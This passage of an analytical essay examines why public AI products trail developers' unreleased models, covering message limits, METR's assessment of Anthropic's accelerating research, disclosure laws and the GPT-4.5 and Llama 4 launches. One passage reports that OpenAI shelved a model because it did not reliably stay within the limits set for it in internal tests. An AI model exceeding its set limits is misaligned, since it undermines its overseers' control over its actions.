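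A message limit can greatly change a person's impression of a model. Suppose a subscriber asks 100 factual questions a day and can send the strong model 200 messages a week before a "mini" version takes over. The strong model then answers 200 of the week's 700 questions, or 29%. At the SimpleQA scores of gpt-5-thinking (55%) and its mini version (22%), about 31% of the answers would be right. With a limit of 3,000 messages, the same strong model would answer every question, and 55% would be right.

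A company can also reduce $U$ by offering a model only on its expensive plans. In February 2025, Altman said that OpenAI was out of GPUs, the chips that run AI models (PC Gamer, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says his company is 'out of GPUs'*), so Plus subscribers got GPT-4.5 later than subscribers to the $200 Pro plan. For a short time, the better base model was on sale, but most paying customers could not use it in the app.

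### Models that a company can't afford to offer

In the extreme case, a company can't offer a model to the public at all. At a dinner with reporters on 14 August 2025, a week after the GPT-5 launch, Altman claimed that OpenAI had such models. "We have better models, and we just can't offer them," he said, citing a lack of capacity. The Verge published the remark, and Roytburg (2025) quotes it in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*.

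Altman had reasons to say this whether or not it was important. He was defending a launch that had gone badly, and at the same dinner he predicted that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centers. Suppose there was a 90% chance he would make the remark if OpenAI had models clearly better than GPT-5, and a 45% chance if it had only slightly better ones or none. An observer who had put the probability of clearly better models at 60% should then have raised it to 75%. These numbers are invented, but a remark that is easy to make and that nobody can check shouldn't change anyone's estimate much more than that.

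Other evidence made the remark believable. The o3 preview had already shown that OpenAI could get results at a cost too high for any mass-market product, and the company had announced its mathematics-olympiad model the month before. It is still unclear from the remark how much better the models were, and whether they were larger networks, which cost more for every token, or models much like GPT-5 that needed far more tokens per answer. A company can offer a model of the second kind cheaply by having it use fewer tokens per answer, but customers then lose much of what made it better.

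Capacity is also a convenient explanation for a competitor's decisions. When Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it cited security, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a memo to investors that month, OpenAI said the real reason was that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. OpenAI stood to gain if investors believed this, because it was competing with Anthropic for their money and had spent heavily on data centers. Anthropic also had good reason to prefer the security explanation, which made it look careful rather than short of chips.

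Both reasons may be true, since a model's expense and its dangerous abilities would each make it awkward to sell. Anthropic's actions as its circumstances change are better evidence than either company's account. If capacity was the main obstacle, Anthropic would probably widen access as it gets new chips, and until then even trusted customers would probably face tight limits and high prices. If security was the main obstacle, Anthropic would probably wait for better safeguards even when it has chips to spare, or release a version that refuses dangerous requests.

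On either account, Anthropic had a stronger model than it sold to the public, so its products understated what it could do. The reason matters for predicting how long that will last. A shortage of chips can ease within months, while a security problem may get worse as models improve.

### When an app gets worse for another reason

In August 2025, many of Anthropic's users reported that Claude's answers had become worse or less consistent. The company investigated and found three separate faults in its infrastructure, in the way it routed requests and in the software that compiles the model for its chips. At the worst hour, on 31 August, one of the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. InfoQ (2025) reports that commenters pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three kinds of hardware. Users who notice a decline in quality often suspect that the company is quietly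 saving computation, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* denies this: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

The denial comes from Anthropic itself and rules out only lowering quality when the servers are busy. A company could say the same and still choose a low reasoning effort for everyone at all hours. But Anthropic also gave a detailed technical account of specific faults, which is harder to invent than a general assurance and explains why some users had serious trouble while others saw none.

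The complaints alone could not have shown whether the cause was rationing or a fault, because rationing would have led to much the same complaints. Anthropic had trouble telling the first reports from the ordinary variation in user feedback and did not start investigating until late August. An outside tester can get better evidence by sending the same questions through the API every day at a fixed setting. Answers that get worse only at busy hours would point to rationing, while a decline that begins on one date and affects only some requests would look more like a fault.

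## How far unreleased models run ahead of public ones

A customer who uses the best model on sale at its highest effort setting may still have a weaker model than the developer's own staff use. The longer that lead is, the more disappointing a launch it could explain, from a slight letdown if the lead is a few weeks to almost any if it is a year. People can estimate the lead from release dates, from how early insiders seem to know about advances, and from the rare cases where a lab lets outsiders study its unreleased models. Most estimates fall between three weeks and six months.

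### Release dates

OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. During that period it launched ChatGPT, which ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. Anyone who took the new app for the limit of what AI could do underestimated that limit by the difference between the two models, and could not have learned this from using the app.

How much capability a six-month lead represents depends on how fast models are improving. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 scores 126.2 on the ECI, and GPT-4o, released fourteen months later, scores 128.8. At that pace, six months adds about one point. At 15 points a year, which is close to the recent rate, it adds 7.5.

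Anthropic's Mythos models are a more recent example. The company let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Claude Fable 5 to everyone in June. If Fable 5 was at least as good as Mythos Preview, the public got that level of ability about two months after the selected organisations. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview even earlier, so their lead over the public was somewhat longer.

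Benchmark results suggest a lead of similar size. *How good is Mythos?*, a post in the newsletter Point Estimate, compared Mythos Preview with the trend in recent progress. The model was ahead of the trend by a month or two on average across many high-quality benchmarks, and by about three months on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, though it may have memorised some of the answers. On cybersecurity tests, it was ahead by a few weeks at most and essentially tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Oddly, this was its smallest lead, even though Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability. A company can evidently have good reason to withhold a model that is only slightly ahead of the trend.

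Release dates are easy to check, but they are an incomplete measure of how far unreleased models are ahead. A developer may keep training a model before release, so the version staff used in the first month can be much weaker than the one that goes on sale. Another company may release an equally good model first, which shortens the public's wait without any change at the first company. This method also excludes models that are never released. The Indian Express notes that METR's list of Anthropic's unreleased models includes one from 2022, identified only by the codename "Unreleased 2022".

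### What insiders know

Redwood Research has estimated that an employee of a leading AI company can predict the course of AI about as well today as a comparable outsider will in about 2.5 months.

An employee's lead over the public in knowledge could be shorter or longer than the lead of the company's best model. Suppose a company has a model four months ahead of anything public. An outsider can guess roughly what it can do by extending the public trend four months, so seeing the model gives an employee an advantage only where the trend is wrong. But the employee may also know about training runs that have just begun, failed experiments and plans for the next model. Knowing these improves a forecast even if the company has no finished model better than its products. An employee who doesn't work on the models may know little more than a customer.

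The figure is a judgement, but comparing OpenAI's base models, a very different method, gives a similar one. The company's best unreleased base model has a log-perplexity of about 0.73, and the one behind GPT-6.2 is probably at about 0.76. At the 2026 rate of improvement of 0.156 a year, that difference is equivalent to 2.3 months. Because both scores are rounded, the gap could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 3 months.

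### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October.

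Outside evaluators normally see much less. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, it had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary. For the longer assessment, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, records of its training efficiency over the years, and forecasts for a future model, according to passages thezvi quotes. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share relevant information.

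#### The unreleased models

METR calls the three recent unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, in the order Anthropic finished training them. If Rodriguez is right that all three are better than anything the public has seen, Model 2 was still ahead of every public model in early November, more than three months after its training ended in July.

The difference in scores looks much smaller. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of informal notes on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart with the help of Claude Opus 5.5. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points more. On the chart's recent trend of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. Dprkay takes the shared dates to mean that each unreleased model comes from the same pretrained model as its public counterpart, which would make it a later or better-trained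 variant of that counterpart. This interpretation is a guess, and the scores are readings from a chart.

The two figures can both be right because they measure different things. A model that is three weeks better than a product can stay ahead for three months if the developer releases nothing stronger in that time, so a long wait for a model is poor evidence of a large gap in ability. Neither figure gives the lead of Model 4, the newest of the three. Because Model 4 scores so well, Dprkay suspects that it belongs to the larger Mythos family.

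#### The doubled pace

METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered evidence it can't publish, and its overall judgement is that the models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

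The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR makes other reasonable analytical choices, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the improvement since then, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

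METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, mostly by assisting researchers, and that other causes played a large role in late 2025. On that guess, if the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, it would be about 1.2 times without AI's help. In informal Slack polls, the company's staff estimated that the newest model made them around 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company equally.

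METR also lists reasons its estimate could be wrong. The estimate would be too high if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, or if the index, which covers tasks with checkable answers, exaggerates improvement on other tasks. It would be too low if growth has sped up again very recently, or if AECI has understated the models' practical effects, as METR thinks it sometimes has.

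According to Epoch AI, the industry's best ECI scores began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. METR's baseline starts a month earlier, so if Anthropic kept up with the industry, the new doubling is relative to a period that was already fast. If Anthropic lagged in those years, its baseline was slow, and some of its later acceleration may have been catching up.

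#### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but it says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Thezvi takes METR to be implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That may be so, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. The redacted evidence therefore might not settle the matter in either direction.

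METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also depends on companies for future access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could reduce that access. But METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, so it is less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

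### Public models understated the rate

Before METR's report, the latest public estimate of the acceleration was 1.7, in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. The difference is small given an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and could be partly chance. But we should also expect public models to show less acceleration than internal ones, even if the delay between them never changes.

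Suppose the best internal model gained 15 points a year until October 2025 and 28.5 points a year, or 1.9 times as many, after that. Suppose also that public models always follow 2.5 months behind. In the year from October 2025, the internal model gains 28.5 points. The public models spend the first 2.5 months of that year repeating the old, slower progress and only then speed up, so they gain

$$15\times\frac{2.5}{12}+28.5\times\frac{9.5}{12}\approx 25.7$$

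points. An outsider would conclude that progress had become 1.7 times as fast. The close match with the published figure is partly luck, since Anthropic and METR fitted trends to many models instead of comparing two dates. Still, the example shows how a constant delay can hide part of an acceleration, although it doesn't distort a steady rate at all. The gap in points also widens in this example, from 3.1 to 5.9, while the gap in months stays the same.

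Unreleased models also help to distinguish a faster trend from a single jump at Mythos, which the public models alone could suggest. Dprkay agrees that METR's data rule out a jump with no change of pace afterwards, but finds that they fit a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate quite well. On that reading, the outlook is less dramatic than METR's headline figure suggests, because a jump that has already happened is weak evidence about next year's progress.

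Anthropic's public statements understated the pace too. In an August report on the risks of its models, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a true factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public wording was therefore technically accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

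METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

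None of this shows that the whole industry has doubled its pace. Over the past year, OpenAI's internal index has risen only slightly faster than Epoch's long-running trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's because it includes more coding and agentic tasks (in which a model uses tools over many steps), while the top end of Epoch's depends more on mathematics. If so, Anthropic may have accelerated mainly in the work its own researchers do most, and outsiders who use its chat app for other things would be less likely to notice.

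### Mathematics from a model nobody can use

In some fields, a company can publish the work of a model it hasn't released. OpenAI's batch of more than 700 proofs in October 2026 came from such a model, as The Next Web reported. Outsiders can check the proofs without access to the model.

Many of the proofs come with a Lean version that software can check, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture, which can be difficult in advanced mathematics. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean version could contain errors. Mathematicians still need to examine those results, so not every manuscript can be counted as a confirmed discovery.

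On Epoch's Erdős problems, OpenAI's batch supplied many of the solutions that raised the total from Astra's 5 to 17, so the unreleased model may have been much further ahead in research mathematics than a gap of three or six index points suggests. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much it spent on each proof or how many attempts failed. Some of the difference may come from a budget that no customer would pay for, in which case the public would not get the same results from the same model at ordinary settings.

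When OpenAI announced its mathematics-olympiad result in July 2025, it planned to wait many months before releasing a model with that capability. That delay is longer than most of the general estimates of the gap between unreleased and public models, but it applies to one kind of task. Developers naturally announce the results in which their unreleased models are most impressive, so outsiders who judge the gap from such announcements will tend to overestimate it.

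### Reasons to hold a model back

A company may hold back a model because it is too dangerous or unreliable for public use, not only because it costs too much to serve. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. If GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November, is at least as good, the decision delayed the public's access to that level of ability by a month or two. Security and a shortage of chips could both have played a part in keeping Mythos Preview from the public.

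Developers also worry that rivals will copy a model by training on its answers. Anthropic made its redactions for a related reason. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Safety and commercial interest are both reasons for this secrecy, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

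A model that speeds up research is also worth more to its owner if competitors don't have it. METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration makes this motive for withholding models more plausible than it was a few years ago. Field and colleagues interviewed researchers, many of whom expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for themselves. However, a company's staff can use a model just as well after its release, so withholding it helps only by denying it to others and perhaps by leaving more chips for research.

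Those benefits have to outweigh the lost sales, and fast progress makes waiting expensive. A model 5 points ahead of rivals' products will lose its lead in four months if they improve by 15 points a year, or in two months if they improve by 30. A developer that keeps the model to itself until then gives up the whole period in which it could have charged the most for it. Companies also need revenue to pay for the next model, and investors want growth. Anthropic was preparing for what could have been the largest share sale in history while METR was examining the company.

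Competition probably keeps most release delays to a few months, except perhaps for models that can do AI research. If one company held a model back for much longer, a rival could sell a comparable one and take its customers. This pressure would weaken if all the leading companies delayed together, whether because they agreed to slow down or because they all ran short of chips.

### What developers must disclose

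The law gives the public little information about the gap between unreleased and public models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the state treats the summaries as confidential. Developers don't have to publish the report that the act requires on a new model until they make the model available to others.

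A developer can therefore comply with California's act without telling the public how capable its unreleased models are, or that it has any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, broadly follows California's approach. The European Union's AI Act ties most of its duties for general-purpose models to placing a model on the market. All three laws mainly address danger, so even a regulator who reads every filing may not learn how far a company's best model is ahead of its products.

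### How much a hidden lead can excuse

If progress runs at $r$ points a year, an estimated lead of $m$ months is worth $rm/12$ points. The table uses the recent rate of about 15 points a year and a doubled rate of 30, which is close to METR's finding for Anthropic.

| Lead over the public frontier | Basis | At 15 points a year | At 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | Scores of two unreleased Anthropic models | 0.9 | 1.7 |
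| 2 months | Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 2.5 months | Redwood Research's estimate of foresight | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| 6 months | GPT-4 before its release | 7.5 | 15.0 |

The 2.5-month row is the most useful rule of thumb, although foresight is only a proxy for a model's lead. It implies the best unreleased model is usually about 3 points ahead of the best public one, or 6 points at Anthropic's recent pace. That gap is noticeable but much smaller than people imagine when they suppose a company privately has something completely different.

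Even those 3 points can't simply be added back to a disappointing score. A forecast based on earlier public products already allows for the usual delay, because those products were also behind the company's internal models. Only a longer delay than usual can explain a shortfall. Suppose a flagship comes out 5 points below the trend of previous flagships. If the frontier is unchanged and scores rise 15 points a year, the delay would need to have grown by four months, from 2.5 to 6.5, to explain the whole shortfall. That is longer than any estimate in the table. At 30 points a year, the delay would need to have grown by only two months, to 4.5, which is quite possible if a developer has just postponed a release for safety reasons.

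These limits apply to the gap between a company's best unreleased model and its best public model at the highest setting. A default product can be much further behind the unreleased model, because routing, small models and short reasoning add to that gap. The limits also apply to an average over many benchmarks, so an unreleased model could be 3 points ahead overall and still solve mathematical problems that no public model can.

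## When a disappointing launch is strong evidence

People can dismiss a weak launch by pointing to routers, small models, short reasoning or unreleased models. With so many explanations available, someone who believes in fast progress may never have to change their mind. Critics have several good arguments against dismissing launches this way, and two launches from early 2025 help test them. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model and one of its most expensive, so cost-cutting can't explain its weaknesses. When Meta released Llama 4, it also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, which it then failed to release.

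### An excuse that fits every result

After any launch, people can claim that the company has a better model internally, whether to excuse a weak product or to suggest that the internal model is even stronger than a good one. Critics object that a claim nobody could disprove is worthless as an explanation. In terms of Bayes' rule, someone who would make this claim whatever happened is treating a weak launch as equally likely whether or not the frontier has stalled. Their likelihood ratio is 1, so no launch can change their belief about whether it has stalled.

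People can legitimately blame a disappointing launch on cost optimization if they said beforehand how far they expected the product to trail the frontier. Suppose an observer expects the frontier to be at 170 on the ECI, with a standard deviation of 3, and expects a flagship product to trail it by 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the product scores 160, 7 points less than expected, the observer should attribute 80% of the shortfall to the frontier ($9/11.25$, its share of the variance). They should lower their estimate of the frontier by 5.6 points, to 164.4, so stating the gap in advance protects their estimate only a little.

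A second observer waits for the score, decides that the gap must have been 10 points, and leaves the frontier at 170. To be consistent, they have to apply the same gap when a launch impresses. If the next product scores 167 and nothing else suggests that the gap has changed, they should put the frontier at 177. If they say 170 again, they have cut the gap to 3 points just to suit the result.

Claims about hidden models can also be tested later. If a company has a model four months ahead of its products, it or a rival should be selling something that good before long, unless safety concerns keep it off the market. OpenAI's chart of log-perplexity scores makes this test easier because it includes an internal model, which Cotra and Denain mark with a hollow square, alongside the released ones. The internal model's lead in pretraining is a little over two months at the 2026 pace of progress.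 Anyone who cites that model to excuse a weak OpenAI launch can therefore claim only a pretraining lead of about that size, although the chart can't show a lead in post-training.

### Why a company would want to show a stronger model

News of a much stronger model helps a company raise capital, attract researchers and keep customers even before the model goes on sale. Critics infer that a company with such a model would let people know about it, so if nobody outside the company has seen any sign of one, it probably doesn't exist.

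Companies can give cost, safety or secrecy as reasons for not showing a model, but these reasons aren't equally good. High costs can stop a company from selling a model to millions of people, but not from demonstrating it. OpenAI demonstrated the o3 preview when a single puzzle cost an estimated $4,560 at the highest setting. Safety is a good reason to withhold a model, but Anthropic still announced Claude Mythos Preview while restricting it to selected organisations. Secrecy is the best reason for saying nothing, because rivals learn from a demonstration how far ahead a company is and that its approach works. When Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, he acknowledged, in remarks quoted by thezvi, that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

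How much silence should count therefore depends on how secretive the company is. Suppose an observer thinks it 40% likely that a company has a much stronger model, and that a company with one would show it within six months 70% of the time. A company without one might still put on a misleading demonstration 5% of the time. If six months pass in silence, the likelihood ratio is $0.30/0.95$, and the observer's estimate should fall from 40% to 17%. For a company that would show such a model only 30% of the time, it should fall only to 33%. (All these numbers are invented.)

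A company's silence is also weak evidence against a small lead, because a model three weeks ahead of the product isn't worth a special announcement. The public first heard of several unreleased Anthropic models from METR in November 2026, and at least two of them seem to have been only slightly ahead.

By then the companies were also showing some of their best unreleased work. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that a research version of Claude helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library say they have formally verified the proof. If so, Anthropic had shown an ability far beyond what an ordinary chat would reveal, without putting the model on sale.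 A company that hints at a far better model for a year but never produces anything comparable deserves much less belief.

### Cost-cutting as a signal

The earlier worked example assumed an 80% chance that a product was cost-tuned, whether or not the frontier had stalled. Critics have reason to doubt that the chance is the same in both cases. A stall could itself lead to cost-cutting, because if larger models no longer bring visible improvements, a company may as well concentrate on making its existing models cheaper.

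Suppose the chance of cost-tuning is 75% if the frontier is on trend and 90% if it has stalled. The overall chance is still about 80% ($0.7\times0.75+0.3\times0.90=0.795$), and the chances of disappointment stay as they were. For a product that is both cost-tuned and disappointing, the likelihood ratio is now

$$\frac{0.75\times0.60}{0.90\times0.80}=0.625$$

instead of 0.75. The table shows how probable it is that the frontier is on trend, starting from 70%.

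| What the observer learns | Cost-tuning equally likely either way | Cost-tuning likelier in a stall |
|---|---|---|
| The product is cost-tuned (before any reviews) | 70% | 66% |
| The product disappoints | 60% | 59% |
| The product disappoints and is cost-tuned | 64% | 59% |
| The product disappoints and is a flagship | 29% | 51% |

The disappointing launch has almost the same effect as before, but confirming that the product was cost-tuned now restores less than one point of belief, down from about four. The last row changes in the opposite direction because the company still builds a flagship, a hopeful sign that partly offsets the bad result.

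Whether the right-hand column is realistic depends on why companies cut costs. They also do it when things are going well, because they have more users than their chips can serve or because rivals have lowered their prices. And a company can stop investing in one method because another works better. If Epoch is right about GPT-5, OpenAI chose a smaller base model because extra computation improved the model more in post-training than in pretraining. That choice suggests that larger pretraining runs were a poor investment in early 2025, but not that AI had stalled.

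It therefore helps to look at a company's spending. In May 2025, while Meta was struggling with Behemoth, it still planned to spend up to $72 billion on capital investment that year, according to Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025). A company that had given up on scale would be unlikely to spend so much, but this is only modest evidence because data centers also serve existing users.

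### What insiders' assurances are worth

Much of what outsiders hear about unreleased models comes from people who work for AI companies or have invested in them. Three Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, argued in December 2024 that journalists and policymakers should stop deferring to these people's forecasts. News outlets had just reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were having trouble with their next models. Industry figures who had promised years of gains from larger models were suddenly promising gains from longer reasoning instead.

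Narayanan and colleagues concede that insiders know how unreleased models perform. But they say this advantage lasts a few months at most and so helps little with a three-year forecast, because many companies are close to the leader and some publish their work. They also give little weight to technical expertise, because AI forecasts mostly extend simple trends and the outcome depends partly on business and society. Industry leaders were far too optimistic about self-driving cars for most of a decade.

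Their main objection is that insiders profit from what they say. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had reason to praise scaling while the company was raising money, and reason to say that scale alone was no longer enough once he ran a start-up with much less capital. TIME noted the same conflict of interest. It also quoted Gary Marcus, a critic whose reputation was at stake on the other side because he had been warning of a wall since 2022. He now thought that "we are stuck".

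Events since then have supported much of the essay. Redwood Research later estimated an insider's foresight at 2.5 months, which fits the essay's "a few months at most". Narayanan and colleagues also warned that it was premature to declare scaling dead, and OpenAI's base models began to improve quickly again in 2026. The researchers expected rapid progress in agents, even though the reasoning model o1-mini then scored only 24% on their test of reproducing published research, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38%.

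They were too doubtful about very long computation, writing that it remained to be seen whether millions of tokens would help with any real problem. Two days later, OpenAI announced the o3 preview, whose most expensive runs used about 57 million tokens per puzzle. That was a weak counterexample, because most of o3's success came from the first six attempts. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to open Erdős problems, some of which cost hundreds of dollars to compute, are a better one.

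Outsiders can also check more of what insiders say than they could in 2024. METR has examined Anthropic's research from inside the company. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR. However, Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Insiders don't always exaggerate. Anthropic's August risk report made its progress sound slower than its private estimates did. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on Axios interviews in November with more than two dozen people who knew about internal discussions, some of whom thought companies should never release certain models. A warning that could reduce sales for the speaker's employer deserves more weight than a boast, although some investors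 may hear it as a boast. The sources are anonymous, and many of them may have been reacting to the same few models, so their accounts shouldn't be counted as independent pieces of evidence.

According to Business Today's summary, the report describes unreleased models as "far more capable" than public ones. That is hard to reconcile with a typical lead of about three index points, unless it refers mainly to fields such as mathematics, cybersecurity and AI research. An insider's claim is most useful when it is specific and others can check it, as with a proof, and least useful when it is a prediction.

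### When the product itself is the question

A firm wondering whether AI can replace its support staff needs to know what it can buy, at what price, and how often the product makes mistakes. It has little use for a model that exists only in a laboratory. Critics argue that the released product is therefore the right thing to measure for questions about jobs and everyday life, and that its weakness is direct evidence that needs no correction for stronger unreleased models.

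Narayanan and colleagues are right about the near term. They distinguish between a model that can do a task and one that does it reliably enough for people to stop supervising it. Their example is a food-delivery app that works only 80% of the time. Someone who used it five times a week would have about one failed order a week, and a better model inside the company wouldn't help. They also expect products to lag behind models, and adoption to lag behind products, so even abilities that are already for sale may take years to affect most workplaces.

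However, the default app is often the wrong product to judge by, because employers can pay for stronger models wherever the work justifies the price. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computation and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Few other workers would answer like this, since these researchers have the best models and their work is unusually well suited to those models.

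Naam makes the critics' case with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. This is better evidence about jobs than a benchmark is. But OpenAI's overall success rates also rose quickly between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight.

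A weak product is therefore good evidence about how AI will affect work this year, but much poorer evidence about later years, when today's most expensive results may be cheap enough to include in ordinary products.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025), OpenAI trained it with more computing power and data than any model it had previously released. OpenAI had also hoped for more from the model. According to Dow Jones, people originally expected GPT-5 around mid-2024, but the project fell behind schedule, and Altman announced in February 2025 that the model would come out as GPT-4.5.

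Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) compares these prices with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, and $15 and $60 for the reasoning model o1. GPT-4.5 thus cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 15 times as much for output.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) includes scores for both GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

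| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test OpenAI reported, but on three of the four in the table it scored below a much smaller model that reasoned before answering. It was strongest in factual knowledge, answering 62.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 47% for o1. Six months later, gpt-5-thinking scored 55%. When OpenAI asked people to compare answers, they preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o between 57% and 63% of the time, depending on the type of question. The preference was clear, but the improvement was small for a price 15 to 30 times as high.

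OpenAI lowered expectations for GPT-4.5 from the start. Altman called the model "giant" and "expensive", Quartz reports, and warned that it would not set benchmark records. In a white paper published with the launch, OpenAI said the model was not a "frontier model". The company said it wasn't sure it would keep offering the model to developers, and in April it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* now recommends GPT-4.1 or o3, which each cost $2 per million input tokens.

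Cost-cutting can't explain any of this, so the launch was strong evidence about OpenAI's method. In early 2025, a larger pretraining run produced broader knowledge and more natural conversation, but reasoning training produced much larger gains in mathematics and coding for less money. The launch did not show that pretraining had stopped working, since GPT-4.5's base model was about as good as one that OpenAI used in 2026.

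The GPT-4.5 launch was much weaker evidence about the frontier. OpenAI had not trained the model to reason at length, but it had already previewed o3, which did reason at length. The company also hinted that GPT-4.5 might later serve as the basis of a reasoning model, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. Within two months OpenAI released o3, which scored 83.3% on GPQA. Anyone who concluded in February that AI was stuck at about 71% on such questions would have been off by 12 points in April. OpenAI's launch page already showed o3-mini's score.

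### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. It designed both to be cheap to run, which could explain some of their weaknesses. But Meta also publicly claimed to have a stronger model internally. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported that Behemoth, the model used to teach Scout and Maverick, outscored GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests.

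Even the smaller models' scores could not be taken at face value. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers, but it had earned that rating with an experimental chat version that differed from the model it released to the public. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

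Meta had planned internally to release Behemoth that April, then postponed it to June, and then to autumn or later. Dow Jones reported in May that Meta's engineers doubted the model would live up to the company's public statements. Nusca (2025) points out in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta had never publicly promised a date.

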